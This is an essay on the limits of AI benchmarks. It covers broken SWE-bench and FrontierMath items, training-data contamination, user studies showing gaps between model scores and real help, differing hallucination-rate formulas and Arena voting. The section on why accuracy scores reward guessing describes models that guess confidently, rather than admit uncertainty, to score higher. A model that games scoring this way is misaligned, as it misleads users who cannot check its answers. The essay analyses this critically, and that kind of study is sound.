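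OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a model that fixed the problem properly but gave its function another name would fail.

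The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If nobody could fairly solve any of those, a flawless programmer would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The audit didn't cover the other 362 problems, so it can't show how often a lenient test passed bad code.

OpenAI told developers to use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. By July it had audited that benchmark too and withdrawn its advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers counted 249. Some of the faults make it easier for a model to pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too thin, so an incomplete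 fix could pass.

By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the models passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may reflect good guesses about what the tests required, and others may be fixes that don't work.

FrontierMath also contained errors, even though its problems have definite answers and expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For the corrected version, released in June, Epoch fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

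These three benchmarks are among the hardest, and hard problems are hard to check, so a test of school geography may well have far fewer errors in its answer key. OpenAI also has an interest in blaming a test when its models fail, although it published examples that other programmers can check. Still, each of these benchmarks had gone through some form of expert vetting or was meant to improve on an earlier one. The first premise of the argument from a record is that the past answers were marked correctly, and a benchmark's fame is not enough to establish that.

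### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers end up in the text a model learns from. OpenAI compares it to showing students the exam paper beforehand. It can happen unintentionally, since the problems in SWE-bench Verified, for example, come from public code, which many developers use to train their models.

To see how far this had gone, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over 15 turns: OpenAI's own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem's wording. In one case Gemini needed only the problem's identification code. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that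 the hidden tests required but the description did not, apparently drawing on the software's later release notes.

Contamination matters to a user because her question probably wasn't on the test. Suppose half of a test's questions leaked into the model's training data, and the model gets all of those right. It then needs to get only 84% of the rest right to score 92% overall. The user's question is like the rest, so the model has a 16% chance of getting it wrong, twice the 8% that the score suggests.

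It is hard to say how much contamination adds to a score. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* cites a benchmark designed to stay out of training data, on which leading models got 10% of the questions right and human experts got 90%. But new benchmarks are usually also harder than old ones, so contamination can't explain all of the drop in models' scores from old to new. Low scores on new tests also go out of date quickly. On SWE-bench Pro, the best models' score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks there than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix.

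A test maker can prevent some leaks by keeping the questions secret. Epoch has made only twelve FrontierMath problems public, although OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark's development, has exclusive access to some of the rest. But secrecy also means that few outsiders can spot errors in the answer key.

Over time, many benchmarks become saturated, meaning the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* that leading models are often near the ceiling on older tests, including MMLU, when tested through the API. That ceiling may be well below 100% if the answer key contains mistakes. At that point, a one-point lead may only mean that a model has guessed or memorised the answers listed in the key for a few faulty questions.

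A saturated test does little to help someone choose between models, but it can still be useful to the daughter, who isn't choosing. If her chatbot correctly answered 97% of a fair sample of questions like hers, that would be good news for her even if every rival did equally well.

### What people ask and what the tests contain

Few benchmarks are a fair sample of what people ask. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and mid-2025, and used a language model to sort the messages by topic. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use. UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* puts practical guidance at around 29% and information seeking at 24%. In about two thirds of the writing messages,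 people wanted ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise work on text they already had.

Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, though it is the only subject of the two SWE-bench tests. EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly*, citing OpenAI, puts health's share slightly higher, at more than 5%. People's use has since moved further from written exam questions. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that multimedia is the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages.

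MMLU overlaps with some of what people ask ChatGPT. About 10% of ChatGPT messages are requests for tutoring or teaching, and a pupil might well ask a question like one of MMLU's. But much of what people ask for has no single correct answer. A workout plan can be good or bad for a particular person in many ways, and there are many decent ways to write a letter to a landlord.

Even within one subject, a benchmark's questions can differ from those users ask. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared the questions in climate benchmarks with real questions people had asked chatbots. The benchmarks concentrated on atmospheric science, which had a share about 63% higher than among the real questions. They included almost nothing on the energy transition, which interested users much more. They also contained far more requests to look up a fact than the real questions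 did.

Researchers use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what its name says. MMLU directly measures how often a model picks the right option on exam questions under a particular set of instructions, though its full name, "Massive Multitask Language Understanding", suggests a very general ability. Someone who reads the score as a measure of understanding, or of how well the model helps people, is making an assumption about how exam results relate to those things. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Values to Benchmarks* that a policymaker can learn little from a score of 88% on MMLU about whether a model can draft letters to citizens.

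There is some reason to expect a chatbot's benchmark score to predict how well it works in practice. People use exams to choose doctors and pilots, and a candidate who fails the written exam would probably do the practical work badly. But examiners have had generations to learn what a pass predicts about human candidates. The most direct way to learn what a benchmark score predicts about a chatbot is to let people use it and grade the results.

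### When a person does the asking

Bean and colleagues (2025) did this for medical advice in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, the trial behind the University of Oxford's warning about chatbots. Doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill and has to decide what to do. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to get help from one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in a control group, from any source they liked. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

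The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

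Some of the loss occurred because people left out details that the model needed. More occurred after the model replied. In most conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition, but often alongside wrong ones, and the user, like Goldman's novice, had to decide which to believe without any means of ranking them. The trial also supports Ute Schmid's complaint about the word "alone", because doctors wrote the scenarios that the models received.

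The result shows that 94.9% was the wrong number for a member of the public to rely on. It doesn't show that chatbots are useless for medical questions, since their users matched a control group that could use search engines and other ordinary sources, which is worth something. The 56.3% matters too, because it measures the decision the patient needs to get right, which is whether to go to hospital. The models were much worse at this than at the quiz-like task of naming a condition, even when given the full scenario.

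ChatBench tried something similar with ordinary test questions. Its 396 MMLU questions, which Chang and colleagues had screened for errors, covered physics, moral scenarios and three levels of mathematics. In the main study, 650 paid participants each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. They earned ten cents for each right answer and could talk to the chatbot however they liked. The researchers also tested each model on its own, asking it every question 50 times.

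The usual letter-only scores were a poor guide to how people did with the chatbot. They differed from the users' results by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 10 points for scores from free written answers. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models wrote freely by themselves, but by 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among people who had first tried the question themselves. Someone choosing between the two models by their test scores would have picked the better one but overestimated how much difference it would make.

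For single questions, the scores were even less informative. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. It would have been around 0.9 if users had ended up with the answers the model gives on its own. Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern of a benchmark, in which the person gives the model the question almost word for word and accepts its answer.

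Chang and colleagues examined conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though the model had been right 50 times out of 50 by itself. In the 300 or so cases with GPT-4o, the model had given the user the right answer only 36% of the time, a wrong answer 21% of the time, and no clear answer 43% of the time. Users ignoring good advice therefore can't explain most of these failures. Often the user had asked a related but vaguer question, for example by leaving out a number that a mathematics problem needed.

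People using Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of the questions, partly because they caught some of its mistakes. With GPT-4o, users did better than the model on only 15% of questions and worse on 57%. Overall, the chatbots helped. Among people who had tried a question first, 54% of the wrong answers became right after a conversation, and only 10% of the right answers became wrong.

In one respect ChatBench was easier than real life, since each participant had a complete, well-written question on the screen, while the daughter has to work out what to ask. But she cares more about the answer than someone earning ten cents does, and may take more trouble over it.

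Trials like these are slow and expensive, but a second language model can play the user instead. Chang and colleagues found that an untrained simulated user did far better than real people because it didn't reproduce their mistakes. After they trained it on some of the real conversations, its results on new questions correlated with real users' results at about 0.64, up from about 0.4. This improvement is useful, but the simulated user can't yet replace real people in trials.

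All the models in both studies came out in 2024, so the exact gaps are out of date. A newer model might well narrow them by asking for the missing dose before it answers. Better exam performance alone might not narrow them, because the models in the Oxford trial already scored close to full marks for naming conditions.

### Testing the product itself

Another approach is to test the finished product. In 2024 Google began putting AI Overviews, summaries written by its language models, at the top of search results. The New York Times asked the start-up Oumi to measure their accuracy, and the Miami Herald reprinted the Times report as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi used the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and found that the Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when they used Google's Gemini 2 model, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google had moved to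 Gemini 3.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) explains how the company got these numbers. A program typed each question into Google and took a screenshot of the Overview. GPT-5 then compared the text with SimpleQA's answer. Oumi calculated the 91% from 1,609 questions, keeping only those for which it could obtain an Overview and find the exact passages the Overview cited. If the excluded Overviews had a different accuracy rate, the 91% doesn't describe them.

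The improvement from 85% to 91% is also less certain than it looks. On the 158 questions that Oumi could compare directly in both rounds, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, a difference of about eight answers. Chance could account for a good part of that difference.

Google replied that the study had "serious holes". Its spokesman objected that one AI had graded another, that SimpleQA contained wrong answers, and that its questions weren't what people search for.

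The objection to AI grading is fairly weak here, because GPT-5 only had to compare each response with the expected answer. People at Oumi also checked a small sample by hand. Wrong answers in the key are a real fault, but they would mostly make the Overviews look less accurate than they are. Google prefers its own corrected version of SimpleQA, which keeps about a quarter of the questions, and Webb says that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three points of each other. Oumi has its own commercial interest, since it sells tools for building models like the one it used to check the Overviews' sources.

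Google's point about real searches has more force. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that it was "somewhat valid", though he approved of testing the product through its ordinary interface. The mismatch could make the score too low or too high. SimpleQA's makers chose questions that older models had got wrong, so the Overviews may do better than 91% on easy everyday searches. But they also excluded questions whose answers change over time, so the test can't measure how often the Overviews get recent events wrong. The Times's report opens with such a case, in which a man asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a news story about it.

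The newspaper also reported that Google must be giving tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles over 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This estimate assumes that every search produces an Overview, which Ortiz points out is not the case, and that people's searches are as hard as SimpleQA's questions. People outside Google can't make a good estimate because they don't know the real mix of searches that lead to an Overview.

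In Google's own test, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked alone. The company says AI Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results first. Someone looking up "how accurate is Gemini 3" could therefore find 72% or 91%, and both figures could be correct.

Oumi graded each Overview only on the fact the question asked for, not on anything else it contained. That is mostly enough when someone wants to know the year Bob Marley's house became a museum (Google's Overview said 1987, and the right answer is 1986). But a question about a painkiller and a blood thinner could not have been included in SimpleQA, because its answer has several parts and depends on the patient's dose and medical history.

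## What a hallucination rate counts

If the chatbot admitted it didn't know about the painkiller, the daughter would wait for the pharmacist. A plausible false answer would be much worse. An accuracy score treats both responses alike because neither earns a mark. A hallucination rate seems to distinguish them, but publishers use the term for several different quantities. On a single test, one of OpenAI's models has a hallucination rate of 26%, 33% or 54%, depending on the formula.

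### Several fractions with one name

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, sorts a model's responses to short factual questions into four groups: correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstained. A model abstains when it declines to give a specific answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the groups with a question whose answer is the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention.

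Write *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the number of responses in each group. Three common rates all count the incorrect answers, but divide them by different totals:

- Wrong answers out of all questions: *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*). This is the rate in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025).
- Wrong answers out of questions answered: *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i*).
- Wrong answers out of misses, where a miss is any response that isn't fully correct: *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*). Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate.

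Before the daughter types her question, she can estimate her chance of getting a wrong answer from wrong answers as a share of all questions. Once she has an answer, she needs wrong answers as a share of questions answered, because the model didn't abstain. The share of misses describes how a model behaves on questions it can't answer correctly. That helps a developer choose a model, but the daughter can't apply it to her answer because she doesn't know whether hers is one of those questions.

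Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, asks models to summarize articles using only what each article contains. Its hallucination rate is the number of summaries with unsupported material divided by the number of summaries the model produced. Summaries are checked only against the article, so a true statement counts against the model if the article doesn't contain it, and a false statement copied from the article doesn't count. The rate excludes refusals, so a model could improve its rate by refusing difficult articles. For this reason, Vectara also publishes each model's answer rate.

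Some theoretical work defines hallucination without regard to truth. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC assessed whole answers to news questions and counted those with at least one significant fault. The data-graphics site Voronoi gives the result as 45%. Because a single fault is enough for an answer to be counted, this kind of rate tends to rise with answer length. If an answer contains ten statements and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A publisher who counted wrong statements instead would report 5% for the same system.

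A seller's claim that a product is "hallucination-free" could refer to any of these quantities.

### The same answers, three rates

OpenAI published results for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, the benchmark of short factual questions that Oumi later used to test Google's AI Overviews. The top half of this table gives OpenAI's figures, and the bottom half gives ratios calculated from them.

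| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, out of questions answered | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, out of misses | 33% | 99% |

The older o4-mini scores two percentage points higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Per hundred questions, it attempts 51 more and gets only two more right. Deducting more than about a twenty-fifth of a mark for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

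The difference between the two models is smaller for someone who already has an answer in front of her. On questions like these, an answer from o4-mini has a 76% chance of being wrong, and one from gpt-5-thinking-mini has a 54% chance. The newer model's main advantage is that it often gives no answer.

A model can have a much lower hallucination rate than another and still be about as likely to mislead someone who reads one of its answers. Jackson and colleagues' hallucination rate is the share of a model's misses that are wrong answers. In their results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, had 16% and 26%. Per hundred questions, GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers (81% of 61 misses) and Haiku about 22 (26% of 84 misses). If we set partly correct answers aside, GPT-5 was wrong in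 49 of 88 answers, or 56%, and Haiku in 22 of 38, or 58%.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing partly because developers judge them on accuracy. If a correct answer earns one mark and anything else earns nothing, a guess might earn the mark but an abstention can't, so a model gets the best expected score by never abstaining. If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will score higher, and a developer who chooses by score will choose it.

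Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another model grade responses to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that answering "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

They also explain why models have gaps to guess about. Spelling follows patterns that a model can pick up in pretraining, the first stage of its learning from text, but birthdays don't. To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. They test this judge on a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random errors, and prove that, approximately,

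(rate of errors in what the model writes) ≥ 2 × (rate of mistakes when it judges).

The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small when possible errors far outnumber valid statements and when the model's probabilities roughly match its training text. For a birthday that never appeared in that text, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, and the model has no way to tell which is right. It can't reliably judge whether a given date is correct, so it must also make errors when it writes one. In a simplified setting, the share of errors is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, a newly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of them wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

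Later training can teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues think accuracy scores hinder this. They propose deducting marks for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 mark, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* marks. If a model has a chance *q* of being right, its expected score from answering is *q* − (1 − *q*)*L*, which is above zero only if *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The model should therefore answer only if it is more than 75% sure when the penalty is 3 marks, or more than 90% sure when the penalty is 9.

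The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests how the choice of score affects the case for making a model more careful. Four models answered SimpleQA's questions, first normally and then with a safeguard that had the model answer twice, compare its answers, and abstain if they were inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%. But accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the questions stated the marking rule, a version of the safeguard scored better than the unprotected model under every penalty tried, including zero.

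This experiment is also evidence against Magnus's view that a user who asks one chatbot several times is little better off than one who asks once. About 72% of Gemini's answers without the safeguard were right, compared with about 87% of those that passed the consistency check. But SimpleQA's questions each have one short answer, and it is harder to tell whether two long replies about a blood thinner agree.

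### How far the argument goes

The arithmetic of the guessing argument is hard to dispute. It is less clear how much of the guessing in today's models it explains.

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a blind guess scores a quarter of a mark on average. On an open question it may score almost nothing. A model that guessed a thousand unknown birthdays would score fewer than three marks on average. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the argument stronger for multiple-choice questions, because a guess on an open question helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. Still, a small gain can change a ranking, as o4-mini's two-point lead showed.

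The same paper separates two ways in which scoring can affect a model. Developers may train a model directly on rewards for correct answers, or choose between finished models by their benchmark scores. A better marking rule changes how they choose between models, but it changes training only when the benchmark is also used for training. There is some evidence that training rewards matter. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. The paper tried its strategy on a set of mathematics problems and describes it as viable, and potentially powerful once improved.

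Telling a model about the penalty may not be enough either. In the *Nature* experiment, all four models were told the penalty for a mistake, yet without the safeguard they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have earned them a higher score. Perhaps they had learned to guess from years of accuracy-based development, as Kalai and colleagues' account suggests. Or they may be poor at judging which of their answers are right, in which case a new marking rule would show developers the problem but not solve it.

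Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and that the way models are scored makes it worse. OpenAI argues that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain. I think much of the dispute is about whether the model has to answer every question. If it does, it will sometimes be wrong, because its sources don't contain some answers, such as an unlisted person's birthday. It could avoid hallucinating entirely by refusing every question, but then nobody would use it.

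A score that penalizes wrong answers can rank a model that answers nothing above most others. Artificial Analysis's main score is 100 × (*c* − *i*) divided by the number of questions, so a wrong answer lowers the score as much as a correct one raises it. A model that abstained every time would score zero, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models in Jackson and colleagues' first results. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

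Kalai and colleagues admit that real users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be, and that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. These categories have no place for an answer like "probably, but check the dose", and a wrong acronym counts as much as a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, which could gain from the change in scoring because its newer model scores lower than its predecessor on accuracy but makes far fewer errors. The SimpleQA figures don't depend on the company's motives, however, and the argument would apply equally to its competitors.

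### Current rates, and a model that changes places

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, different models lead on different measures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its score on the benchmark's main measure, now called the net score, is 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly (68 minus 46). These wrong answers make up roughly 24% of the questions it answered (again setting partly correct answers aside) and roughly 69% of those it did not answer correctly.

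Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and its hallucination rate is 11% of misses. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and only about 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Carbon looks like the better choice on this test for someone who can't check the answers.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but isn't in the top three for accuracy or net score. Its net score can't be much above 46, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Whether it ranks as the most reliable model or outside the top three depends on the measure. The rankings also change quickly. Before the October revision, GPT-5.5 led on accuracy with 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate with 17%, according to Artificial Analysis.

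The rank of an older Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, varied even more between publishers in late 2025. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that it led AA-Omniscience's main score with 13 points, compared with 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus. On Vectara's new leaderboard, published around the same time, it had a hallucination rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a much lighter model, led that leaderboard with 3.3%.

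These results don't contradict each other. AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall without any documents. Vectara supplies a document and tests whether the model sticks to it, so a model gets no credit for what else it knows and may lose marks for adding it. Vectara's rate would be closer to what the daughter needs if she pasted the painkiller's leaflet into the chat and asked for a summary, while AA-Omniscience's would be closer if she asked the model to answer from memory.

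Vectara's figures also depend on its own detection model, which gives each summary a score between 0 and 1 and counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. A detector's mistakes matter most when hallucinations are rare. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of sound summaries and caught 80% of faulty ones, a model with faults in 3% of its summaries would get a published rate of about 7%, and two thirds of the flagged summaries would be sound. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of whom work or have worked at Vectara, present another automated judge, FaithJudge, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, in response to the limitations of existing detectors.

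*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, reports accuracy averaged over four tasks: answering questions from memory, with web search, from a supplied document, and about images. Kaggle, an online platform for data science competitions, runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025), an AI-written summary with light human editing, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 68.8%, and that even the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time.

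That conclusion doesn't follow from the score, because the other 31.2% includes questions the model declined to answer. In the summary's figures, Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of the questions it had to answer from memory, and GPT-5 declined 13%. GPT-5 was right on 55.7% of all the questions and 64.3% of those it attempted. Subtracting 55.7 from 100 would put its error rate at 44%, but it answered only about 31% of all the questions incorrectly.

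### Hard questions and everyday ones

Hallucination tests are hard on purpose. A person who doesn't know this may well decide never to use a model with a hallucination rate of 69%. Artificial Analysis aims for questions that only an expert in the field could answer, tries them on many leading models, and keeps a set that challenges them. In version 1.1, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell even though the models hadn't changed. Vectara also made its test harder by replacing its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some of them far longer and as technical as a device manual. Hallucination rates rose as a result, which the company had intended.

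Voronoi nevertheless presented Artificial Analysis's figures from December 2025 as what users encounter "in real-world deployments". Jackson and colleagues warn that even the comparison between models may not carry over to questions of different difficulty. Their rate is especially easy to misread because its denominator leaves out every correct answer. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions a model doesn't answer correctly gives the share of all questions it answers wrongly. If Fable 5.1 answered 95% of a person's everyday questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 69% of the rest, it would be wrong on about 3.5% of all the questions.

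Chatbots may also hallucinate more often in everyday use than a published rate suggests. Artificial Analysis tells each model to answer only if it is confident, and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. Few users say this, so they may get guesses that the model would have withheld in the test. The company also rewrites or removes ambiguous questions, which nobody does for the daughter before the chatbot answers her. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

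### Search, and what real use would show

Web search usually helps. In Hacks/Hackers' summary of the FACTS results, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search, GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%. The two tasks use different questions, so the differences don't measure the effect of search alone. For Opus, some of the change may also come from fewer refusals. On SimpleQA, which offers a closer comparison, Google found a 28% error rate for Gemini 3 alone, and Oumi found a 9% error rate for AI Overviews. However, the two tests used different selections of the SimpleQA questions, and AI Overviews is a finished product rather than a model alone.

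Kalai and colleagues point out that search can't remove the reason to guess. If a search finds nothing useful, an accuracy score still rewards making up an answer over admitting failure. Search also doesn't help with mistakes that aren't caused by missing facts. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. The right answer is one, and the question contained all the information needed to find it.

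The most useful rate for an ordinary user would come from a sample of questions people actually ask, answered with the product's usual tools switched on. Only the provider has those conversations. Unlike a SimpleQA question, a message about a father's knee has no answer key, so the provider must pay experts to mark the answers or let another model check each claim, which brings back the problem of an unreliable judge. OpenAI announced that GPT-5 has significantly fewer hallucinations, especially when it reasons before answering, but the only rates in the announcement come from SimpleQA.

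The broadcasters' study is closer to everyday use, because people ask chatbots about the news. But its 45% can't be compared with SimpleQA's 26%, or used to predict how often a chatbot will be wrong about medicines. The 45% is the share of answers with a significant fault, and an answer can seriously mislead readers about a news story even when most of its statements are true.

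## Chatbot rankings made from public votes

People can say which of two replies they prefer even when a question has no answer key. Arena, the best-known public ranking of chatbots, is based on millions of such choices, and it may well be where the daughter saw her chatbot in second place. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, calls it the go-to place for "vibes-based evaluation" of language models and says that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

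### From a vote to a rating

A visitor to Arena types a question. The site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". She can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Arena reveals which models wrote the answers only after she votes.

Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others and many pairs never meet. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks sports players. It gives each model *i* a strength *π*ᵢ and assumes that

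(chance that *i* beats *j*) = *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ).

A model with strength 3 should therefore beat a model with strength 1 in three votes out of four. A computer looks for the set of strengths that makes the actual votes most probable. Arena then converts the strengths to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. If one model leads another by *d* points, it should win a share of

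1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of the decided votes, meaning those that pick a winner.

| Lead in points | Expected share of decided votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 30 | 54% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A 30-point lead can look large on a leaderboard, but voters would still prefer the lower-ranked model's answer 46 times in 100.

The ratings only compare models with each other, so adding 100 points to every model would change none of the predictions. Arena therefore has to fix the scale by hand. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that it does this by giving one older model a score of 1,114, and that it counts a tie as half a win for each side. Because the ratings are relative, they don't show how often a model is right. If every model on the list became much worse at questions about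 medicines, the ratings could stay the same.

A "both are bad" vote comes closest to an absolute verdict. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed during that time. On average, 17.1% of the votes rejected both answers. Voters were becoming harder to please, as that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models and also rose among votes by the same people. But they still preferred the same models. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

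Across the whole site, a typical model from August 2024 had an expected score of 78% against a typical one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 rating points. Yet people rejected both answers about a fifth of the time at the start and at the end of that period. These rejections don't give a success rate either, because people may reject an answer that is false or one that only falls short of what they have come to expect.

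### What a voter can see

Suppose the daughter takes her painkiller question to Arena. One answer says the two drugs are safe together, and the other warns against combining them. Like Goldman's novice, she has to judge by what she can see, such as a clear layout or a reassuring list of precautions. Her vote will count as much as a pharmacist's. Votes like hers don't satisfy the first premise of the argument from a record, that someone marked the past answers correctly.

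For many other requests, the voter is the best judge. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Search Arena* that only the person who wrote a question knows what she wanted from it. If the daughter asks for a firmer letter to her landlord, she is the best person to choose between two drafts. They studied a section of the site for models that search the web, and even there only 19.3% of the questions were simple requests for a fact.

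The French government runs a similar site called Compar:IA. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 decided votes from it (Zilinskas works for the platform). They added measures of presentation to the Bradley-Terry model and found that answers with more bold text won more often than their models' ratings predicted. When the analysis included only formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, equivalent to 30 rating points. The figure fell to 11%, or about 18 points, when the analysis also included length and language. Longer answers and answers with more varied vocabulary also did better.

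Bold text had a 36% advantage on health questions and a 22% advantage across all topics under the same method, although estimates for single topics are less certain. The advantage was much smaller when people had exchanged more than one message with the models before voting. These people may have begun to pay less attention to layout, or they may differ in other ways from people who vote after the first exchange.

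These results don't prove that bold text wins votes by itself. A model that understands a question well may also organise its answer well, so a voter who prefers the tidy answer may be using a reasonable clue. Zilinskas and colleagues say that settling this would take an experiment that changes the presentation but keeps the content the same.

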